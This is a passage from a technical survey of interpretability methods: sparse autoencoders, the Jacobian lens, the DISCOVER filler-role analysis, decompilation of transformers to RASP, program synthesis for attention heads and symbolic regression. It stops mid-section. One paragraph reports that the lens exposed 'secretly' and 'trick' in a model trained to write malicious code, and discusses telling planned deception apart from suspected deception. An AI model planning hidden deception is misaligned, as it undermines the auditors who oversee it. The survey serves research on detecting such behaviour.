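More training data makes features more reproducible, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has had enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier.

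They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a random part of the data eventually leads to the same features as training on all of it. One condition is that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features. If several dictionaries minimize the loss equally well, it is impossible to tell which one is right, however much data is used.

### Features that split and merge

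The features also depend on the dictionary size. Researchers at Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. One of these responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one. The larger dictionary has a lower penalty even though it adds no information. In the two-unit layer, the vector for baking and chess together is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can reconstruct it from two features with a penalty of 2λ, or from a single "baking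 and chess" feature in that direction with a penalty of λ.

Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting features from one GPT-2 autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now contained it twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain features that are combinations of others.

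Leask and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

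In an extracted rule, "the text is about Einstein" may therefore be one condition or a conjunction of several, depending on the dictionary size the analyst chose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that works best for the task.

### What the features leave out

The reconstruction x̂ never matches x exactly. To find out how much this matters, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. They compare this with the loss of the original model and with the loss when all the activations at that point are set to zero:

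loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Leask and colleagues report these figures for four of their GPT-2 autoencoders:

| Dictionary size | Active features per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest, and its squared error is 58% lower. But the last doubling in size reduced the error by only 6%, so adding features alone seems unlikely to remove the rest.

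Loss recovery is measured against a model with all its activations at that point removed, so even a recovery of 98% can leave a meaningful gap. If removing them raised the loss from 3 to 13, a 98% recovery would leave a loss of 3.2, about 7% above the original. No feature captures whatever causes the difference, so it has no name and can't appear in any rule built from the features.

### Names that mislead

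A description can fit most of a feature's activity and still fail where a reader would expect it to hold. Paulo and Belrose mention a known problem called absorption. An autoencoder may have a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for the word "lion". When the text contains "lion", the specific feature may activate while the general one does not. Someone who treats "starts with L" as a rule for when the general feature is active will be wrong about "lion", and a random sample of texts may not contain this exception.

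A plausible name also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible descriptions. The activations of these untrained networks still depended on the input text, so an autoencoder could find patterns in them. Analysts can check whether a set of names reflects training by running the same procedure on a random network of the same size, which serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

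Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on activations chosen at random with autoencoders trained on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The second group usually reconstructed activations less accurately, but the descriptions of their features scored higher in 79% of the comparisons.

Forcing activations into discrete codes doesn't give them names either. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) assigned a video model's activations to the nearest of eight learned codes. The mix of codes differed between contrasting kinds of action, such as movements with different grips. But a code carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action, while telling two equally common kinds apart takes 1 bit.

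### Names from the model's own vocabulary

A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 gives directions names without asking another model to describe them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens, which labels a direction with the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it contains how much each number in the model's final layer would change if one number in an earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later positions:

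J = average of (change in the final layer / change in the earlier layer)

To read an activation vector h from the earlier layer, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps, which turn a vector into probabilities for tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and "norm" rescales the vector. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If "bug" is near the top, activations like this one make the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce the word "bug" now or later. The average is over many contexts because in a single context a direction might raise the probability of a word for reasons that apply only there.

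When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words would be useful to an auditor because they didn't appear in the model's text.

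The researchers also suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so these representations affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the representations to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether the model has any subjective experience.

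The lens's names have a clearer basis than those of sparse autoencoders, because they follow from a calculation of how a direction affects the output. But the basic lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The lens cannot read most of the model's features, so a missing word is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept. The vocabulary contains more tokens than a layer has activations, so the same activation vector can be split into words in many ways, and researchers have to choose how many words to allow.

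The output is also only a list of words. "Secretly" and "trick" could appear because the model is planning to deceive someone or because it suspects someone is deceiving it. Telling these cases apart requires a description of who does what to whom.

### Fillers and roles

A list of features doesn't contain this information. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because adding vectors in a different order gives the same sum. A list of features also doesn't meet the stricter definition of a symbolic representation, which requires rules for combining symbols.

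McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether activations contain structure of this kind. They describe a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The method, called DISCOVER, adds up the tables for all the pairs and turns the sum into a vector as long as the network's own:

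E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Pairs of letters make a simple example. Let A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). The letters are easy to see in these vectors, but W and b can make them harder to see. If W replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference, and b adds 2 to the second result, CA becomes (4, 4) and AC becomes (4, 0). A network can still recover the letters and their order with simple linear operations.

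The procedure has three steps:

1. The analyst chooses a role scheme, which determines the role of every element in an input.
2. A program trains the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that E is as close as possible to the network's own activation vector for the same input.
3. For new inputs, the program replaces the network's vector with E, lets the rest of the network run, and counts how often the whole output is correct.

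### Reversing lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues first trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Each network reads the whole list, stores it in a single vector, and produces the output from that vector. All ten reversed every list in the test set of 5,000. The researchers then compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of Z in the list Q M Z C | Result |
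|---|---|---|
| From the left | Third | Poor |
| From the right | Second to last | Nearly as good as two-sided |
| Two-sided | Third from the left and second from the right | At least 99.98% correct for every network |
| Neighbours | Between M and C | Worse than two-sided |
| No positions | Present | Poor |

With two-sided roles, the worst of the ten approximations led to only one wrong output in 5,000. Positions from the right matter more for this task, which makes sense because the network has to produce the last letter first.

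There are only 21 two-sided roles, compared with 729 roles based on neighbours, so the number of adjustable values doesn't explain their success. The method can also detect when a network doesn't store positions. The scheme without positions worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Two-sided roles also worked for three other types of network and for two more tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. The lowest average across all the combinations was 97.3%.

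### Results on language models

A transformer has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used its activations for the full stop at the end. They tested seven language models from different families, with up to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list of words from the activations at the full stop. They then gave this decoder the approximations from DISCOVER in place of the activations.

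The decoder perfectly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from either the activations or the approximations. For lists of three to five nouns, approximations that used two-sided positions worked about as well as the activations. For more complex sentences, two-sided positions worked much better than grammatical roles, which suggests that the activations at the full stop mainly record word order.

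For the complex sentences, the decoder was often more accurate with the approximation than with the model's own activations. In the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, its accuracy was 96% with the approximation and 71% with the activations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model stores the structure imprecisely and that DISCOVER removes the noise. This is plausible, but it also means that the approximation doesn't reproduce the mistakes that the real activations cause.

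A decoder that the researchers trained can't show what the language model itself uses, so they had GPT-OSS solve problems in arithmetic, logic and Python, and rewrite English sentences in three other tasks. They replaced its activations for the variable parts of the input in all 25 layers and let the model produce its answer. The roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's activations also included the tokens before it. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

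These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the logic problems correctly, so the problems it got wrong with the approximations may differ from those it got wrong without them.

### Editing one part of a representation

If the whole representation is a sum of filler-role pairs, an analyst should be able to replace one pair and leave the others alone. To change the third letter of Q M Z to U, one computes

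new vector = network's vector − W(f_Z ⊗ r_third) + W(f_U ⊗ r_third)

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. For example, they changed 3 to 8 in the representation of −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked in 97.8% of cases.

Edits can also change an element's role in a sentence. The measured adjective edits moved the adjective from the object to the subject. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS responded as if the economists had been polite. This worked in 98.0% of cases, and moving a whole relative clause worked in 95.8%. In principle, an edit can also move an adjective from the subject to the object, so that a network treats "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

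An element's role seems to be stored in more places than its identity. When the researchers edited only the activations of the element's own token, replacing its filler still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less often because other tokens' activations also contained information about the role.

These edits are much stronger evidence than the approximations alone, but DISCOVER might still have learned a separate vector for every pair, such as "C in third place", with no general rule for combining letters and positions. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of its training. Without a general rule, DISCOVER could only place the letters from new pairs at random, and with three new pairs it would be right one time in six. It did much better than this for all the networks except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the ordinary transformers that interleaved letters.

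### What DISCOVER assumes

DISCOVER tests only the role schemes the analyst supplies. If a scheme fails, the activations may have no such structure, or the analyst may have chosen the wrong roles. This limitation was manageable in the experiments because the inputs were short and regular, and a simple program could have solved every task. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the roles a model might use.

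Even when DISCOVER succeeds, the network may also be using a simpler structure than the one that fits. Two-sided roles include positions from the left, so DISCOVER could imitate a network that counts only from the left by ignoring the positions from the right. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this. They aimed to show that some structure of this kind fits, and did not remove unnecessary parts to find the simplest one. A good fit also doesn't distinguish between several other mathematical schemes for combining fillers and roles, because they are special cases of the same formula.

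McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are approximately but not exactly symbolic, which fits the finding that the edits usually worked but failed nearly one time in ten. They stress that the formula describes the vectors a network produces, not how the network computes them, so the network need not calculate any tensor products.

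## Rewriting a network's computation as a program

The steps a network takes to turn one vector into the next amount to a program. Researchers have extracted whole programs from small transformers trained on a single task. For larger language models, they have so far described only single components or the computation for a single prompt.

### The language D-RASP

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Later work used RASP and its dialects to study which tasks a transformer could solve, but that work doesn't show that a trained transformer runs such a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the trained weights and translates them into a dialect called Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP.

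A D-RASP program begins with two variables. At each position in the input, "token" records which symbol is there and "pos" records the number of the position. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1. Four operations do the rest:

- Select compares positions. For the current position i and each position s up to i, it computes a score v(i)ᵀ A w(s), where v and w are variables and A is a table of numbers. If both variables contain a single 1, the score is just one entry of the table.
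- Aggregate turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average of a variable over the positions.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens. The program adds up all such scores to make its prediction.

Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head, and element-wise operations do the work of the feed-forward step.

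One of the extracted programs copies a list in which no number occurs twice. Suppose the network has read the list 14, 23, 6, 9 and has already written 14 and 23:

| Position | Token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | |
| 2 | 14 | start marker |
| 3 | 23 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | separator | 9 |
| 7 | 14 | separator |
| 8 | 23 | 14 |

The first select and aggregate fill in the last column by reading one position back. The second pair searches that column for the current token, 23, finds it at position 4, and returns the token there, 6. The program handles the separator as a special case so that the copy starts with the first number. A constant in the last line favours the end marker when nothing is left to copy. Interpretability researchers already knew this mechanism as an induction head, but here the procedure found it automatically.

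### An exact translation

The translation works because a transformer builds its vectors by addition. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are the token and position variables, and E and P contain the network's vectors for tokens and positions. An attention head compares two such vectors using its matrices Q and K. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

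score(i, s) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tₛ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pₛ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tₛ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pₛ

Each expression in brackets is the table for one select operation. The numbers in Q and K refer to unnamed hidden units, but the rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions. An entry might mean "if the current token is 10, give this score to a 15". The size of each table doesn't depend on the number of hidden units in the network.

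Layer normalization makes this translation difficult. Before each step, the network subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of its parts can't be separated. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant learned separately for each normalization. If this leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the resulting program provably gives the same output as the network for every input. They cite earlier work in which language models lost little performance from this replacement after some further training.

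### How fast the program grows

The exact program is usually far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the network. Each layer keeps all the existing variables, each attention head adds an aggregated copy of each existing variable, and the feed-forward step adds one new variable. With four heads, the number of variables grows from n to 5n + 1 per layer.

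The number of lines grows even faster, since each head needs a select operation for every pair of variables. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward step into functions of a single variable, which are easier to interpret. This makes the program longer at first. Their formula for program size gives these totals for four heads per layer:

| Layers | Variables | Lines | Variables after splitting | Lines after splitting |
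|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 38 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 56 | 612 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 281 | 13,606 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 1,406 | 331,700 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same construction would produce about 49 trillion variables even without splitting.

### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues first remove connections between whole components, then paths through the remaining ones, and finally individual select operations, without ever writing out the full program. To remove a connection, they replace what it carries with a value that is the same for every input. This intervention shows whether the network needs the information.

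Every connection gets a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. Training adjusts these numbers and the constants to minimize

difference between the original and the pruned network's outputs + λ × (sum of all θ)

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely. The researchers try many values and choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs for which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. This measure is strict for long outputs. If a program agreed with the network on 99.8% of tokens, and its disagreements were independent, it would match only about 90% of 50-token outputs.

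Huang and colleagues call a program above this 90% threshold "causally faithful". They say they chose the threshold by common sense. It measures fidelity, though, and the evidence about causes comes from the pruning.

The last step replaces the tables and functions with simple primitives from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal", "one position back" or "keep only the largest entry". The researchers accept a replacement only if the match stays high enough. In the final programs, 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations are primitives. A person still has to interpret the rest by looking at the table or testing the function on examples, so a three-line program can take longer to understand than its length suggests.

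### Results by task

The researchers trained small transformers, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to the longer inputs. On each of these tasks, the best network was right on 97.9% to 100% of inputs with more than 100 tokens, and the method could decompile all eight of these networks. The other three tasks were copying with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even. No network generalized on these, and none could be decompiled.

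For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the exact program for a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the one for a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs, which average the token variable over all positions and predict the symbol with the largest share.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep uses averages to count open brackets. Aggregate returns only shares, but every input contains exactly one start marker, so the marker's share is one divided by the input's length. After the start marker and "((()", 60% of the tokens are opening brackets, 20% are closing brackets and 20% are start markers. Opening brackets exceed closing brackets by 40%, which is twice the start marker's share, so two brackets are still open. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least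 one is open, and the end of the string if none are open.

The sorting program uses a table instead of a primitive. The table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above the current one. If the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 4, then 9 gets the most weight. A function then keeps only the largest entry. When no larger number is left, the weights are nearly equal, and the function produces the end marker.

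Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks per task that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Networks that generalized | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majorities of three interleaved sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
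| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of neighbours | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Networks that generalize are usually the ones that can be decompiled, but the table has exceptions in both directions. On the task of finding the majority among 0s and 1s, ten networks had six different pruned graphs but yielded the same program, because a program does not record which head or layer carries out a step. Repeating the pruning on the same network also gave fairly stable results. For 10 of 21 networks, every run above the 90% threshold produced the same program.

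Programs that look different may still do the same thing. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use model checkers to test whether programs in C-RASP, a related language, do the same thing. However, they learn these programs from example strings rather than from weights.

### Why networks that fail on longer inputs resist decompilation

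One of the networks trained to count was correct on every input of up to 50 tokens but wrong on every input of more than 100. Such a network has probably learned shortcuts that work only for the input lengths in its training data. If so, there may be no short program to extract. This fits a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task.

The experiments suggest that these networks do compute their answers in a more tangled way. Replacing the division in layer normalization with a constant changed their outputs too much for any program to reach 90%. When Huang and colleagues kept the original normalization and only removed connections, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections.

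Decompilation could also fail because of the long test inputs, on which the program has to reproduce the network's answers even when they are wrong and may follow no pattern. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and compared programs and networks only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the networks could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero, so even a network that is nearly perfect on the training lengths may not contain a simple algorithm. The programs for the first three don't match the networks on longer inputs, so they don't explain why the networks fail there.

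Huang and colleagues seem only partly right to regard failed decompilation as a finding about the network rather than a weakness of the method, because a failure doesn't prove that a network has no simple algorithm. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The method could decompile only 9 of the 14 networks that generalized. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not for 3, although changing one number in the program for depth 4 is enough to solve that task. The network for depth 3 may use layer normalization in a way the method can't express. The method also works best on networks that behave well, which is inconvenient because auditors often need to understand the ones that don't.

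The researchers doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. But they think one might contain short programs for individual tasks.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe one attention head at a time, which avoids the growth in program size. They give up exactness and have a language model guess what each head does. The procedure has four steps:

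1. Run the model on short children's stories and record how much attention the head pays from each token to every earlier one.
2. Give a summary of the strongest connections to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that predicts the attention weights from the text alone.
3. Compare the function's predictions with the real weights, show the language model the best and worst examples, and ask for one revision.
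4. Choose the best program for the head on new stories.

The library contains a program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B. It cost about $150, or 9 cents per program.

The programs' score is the overlap between predicted and real attention weights:

overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, although the program puts 70% of the weight in the right place. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, so the programs put roughly 82% to 88% of the weight in the right place. The overlap was lower for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, which makes their patterns harder to predict.

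These averages call for some caution because an appendix gives lower ones for two of the models, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. It also describes Llama's matches as moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the overlap rises with model size.

For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, a program that the language model wrote for another head fitted better than the one it wrote for that head. Choosing each head's program from the whole library raised the mean overlap from 28% to 67%. The method therefore succeeds more because it searches a large library than because the language model can explain a particular head.

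### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by replacing each model's attention weights with the programs' weights, starting with the best-matched heads, and measuring perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions.

Replacing 25% of the attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama with programs raised perplexity by an average of "as low as" 16%, according to the paper's abstract. Using programs for the wrong kind of head raised perplexity by over 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced.

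Deleting the heads altogether provides a more revealing comparison. In TinyLlama, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads to be replaced are mostly attention sinks, which give nearly all their weight to the first token and contribute little to the output. Such heads are easy to write programs for. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than deletion however many heads were replaced, so they must capture something that matters for predicting text.

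Replacing 30% to 40% of the models' heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But deleting heads instead had nearly the same effect until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so the evidence doesn't support Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that their programs almost completely capture the role of the replaced heads. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for accuracies near 50%.

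Even a program that perfectly predicted where a head attends would not describe what information the head passes on or what later layers do with it. The program also works from the text, while the real head works from activations that earlier layers computed.

### Formulas for other components

Symbolic regression can describe components that compute numbers. It searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, usually by making random changes to a population of formulas and keeping the best. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, fits formulas to them, and can replace the part with a formula.

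The search produces a list of formulas, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. To choose between them, the software calculates how much each formula improves on the previous one for its extra length:

score = −log(new error / previous error) / (new length − previous length)

Suppose a formula of length 3 has an error of 0.5, one of length 5 has an error of 0.01, and one of length 9 has an error of 0.009. The second formula scores 1.96 and the third scores 0.03, so the software picks the second.

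This works well when the network's structure divides the problem into simple parts. Tan and colleagues trained graph neural networks to predict how particles move. One component of each network computes the effect of one particle on another, and the network adds up these effects. The formulas for this component recovered the correct force law in all four systems tested, including springs and electric charges. Fitting a formula directly to the motion of all the particles did not work, because the search had to find both the force and how forces combine at once.

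A formula fitted to a network can also be more accurate than the network. In an experiment on a chaotic system, the formulas predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network did. This is useful for science, but it makes the formula a less faithful description of the network.

Language models are harder to rewrite as programs. Tan and colleagues replaced feed-forward steps in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers, choosing the layers where replacement did the least harm. To make the search for replacements feasible, they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, using the directions in which the activations vary most. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.444. Replacing four raised it by about 3, but the model generated text 9.8% faster and used 10.7% less memory.

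At most settings, compressing the activations but keeping the original feed-forward step raised perplexity almost as much as replacing that step with formulas. The main difficulty is therefore the compression rather than the formulas. The formulas make the model faster but not much easier to understand, because their 32 input numbers have no names.

The same paper fits formulas to the answers that Llama 3.2 1B gives to arithmetic questions. For multiplication, the software chose

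x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

where the correct formula is x₀x₁. Tan and colleagues see such formulas as evidence of systematic errors in what the model has learned. However, this is output-based extraction, so it can't show how the model multiplies. The sine term may simply help the formula fit a few wrong answers. The correct formula was also among the candidates for multiplication, addition and temperature conversion, but the selection rule preferred a longer one each time.

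### Graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph can cover all the layers of a large model, but for only one prompt at a time. Its nodes are the features that are active for that prompt and the input and output tokens. Its connections show how much each feature contributes to later ones. An attribution graph revealed the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

Anthropic published the method in 2025. In their study of Claude, published in the company's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers say the method explains about a quarter of prompts. They caution that this share is difficult to quantify and that their examples are cases where it worked.

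A graph for one prompt is not yet a program, because a program has to cover many inputs. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the copying task. The next number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit needs a connection from every position, and a longer list needs a larger circuit. The D-RASP program covers lists of all these lengths with one select operation. Turning the graph for 36 + 59 into a program for addition would similarly require comparing graphs for many sums and showing that the same kinds of features have the same role in each.

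Some parts of a network's computation recur across prompts. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points to Anthropic's finding that a model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But similar circuits for translations of one prompt fall far short of a rule that covers new prompts.

### Networks built to become programs

Extraction is easier if the network's designers plan for it. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is designed for this purpose. It follows an earlier method, MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues published in 2024 for recurrent networks trained on simple algorithms. MIPS uses an additional small network to convert the recurrent network's hidden states into whole numbers, then uses symbolic regression to write the computation as Python code. It needs a finite number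 of states, so it doesn't work for tasks with continuous values.

The Discrete Transformer avoids the conversion by keeping its intermediate results separate from the start. It appends the output of each step to a list as a new number, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the output to a shared vector, where features can overlap. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each feed-forward unit usually combines only two numbers.

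These choices have to be gradual at first because training works by small changes, so Zhang and colleagues lower a temperature τ from 10 to 0.1 during training. With a softmax, scores of 2 and 1 give a split of 52% to 48% at τ = 10, but at τ = 0.1 the first option gets over 99.99%. By the end of training, the inputs to each part of the network are settled.

The extraction then treats the two kinds of parts differently. For each attention head, it tests whether the head always looks back a fixed number of positions, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. For each feed-forward unit, it finds a formula by symbolic regression. Finally, it works backwards from the output and substitutes these descriptions until only the inputs are left. For a network that has to tell whether the last two bits differ, this produced code that simplifies to

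y = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

The formula gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs solved 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers perfectly, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. The failures included division by 3, with 67% accuracy, and a task about motion in a magnetic field, with 2%. The researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula language couldn't express, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

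The program also depends on the restrictions that the designers impose. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used its feed-forward units, but when the researchers removed these, it learned an attention head that picks the maximum. For a simulated spring, it usually learned yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, but without access to the last two results, it learned the equivalent equation yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Designers can use such restrictions to steer the network toward a particular form of solution, but this also means that the data alone don't determine the program.

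Zhang and colleagues say their design reduces the network's expressive power. Each head copies only one value and each unit reads only a few, so combining information from a whole sequence may take more layers as the sequence gets longer. They tested only small networks on simple algorithms, and such a design may not be able to learn language well.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers impose a milder restriction. They are language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each unit has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares them with ordinary, dense models that predict their training text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest sufficient circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only these circuits severely impaired performance, so the model relied on them.

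The factor of 16 compares models that predict text equally well, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to reach that level with so few connections. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which suggests that it is considerably harder. OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to convert activations between the two. This could help explain a model that nobody designed for extraction, if the two models compute their answers in the same way.

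The later paper finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, so its figure for all weights is higher than its figure for nonzero weights. A weight with a clear explanation on one kind of text may contribute differently on other text, since the same weight can take part in many circuits.

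## Testing whether an extracted description is the network's own

Zhang and colleagues extracted the formula xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁ for whether two bits differ. It gives the right answer for every input, but as with the two programs for adding digits, that doesn't show which steps a network takes. Finding out requires intervening inside the network, and even then the results sometimes fit several descriptions.

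### Two programs for "exactly one of a and b"

If the two bits are a and b, one program computes "exactly one of a and b" as `(a or b) and not (a and b)`, and another computes it as `(a and not b) or (b and not a)`.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Answer of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
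| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small networks of on/off units can run either program:

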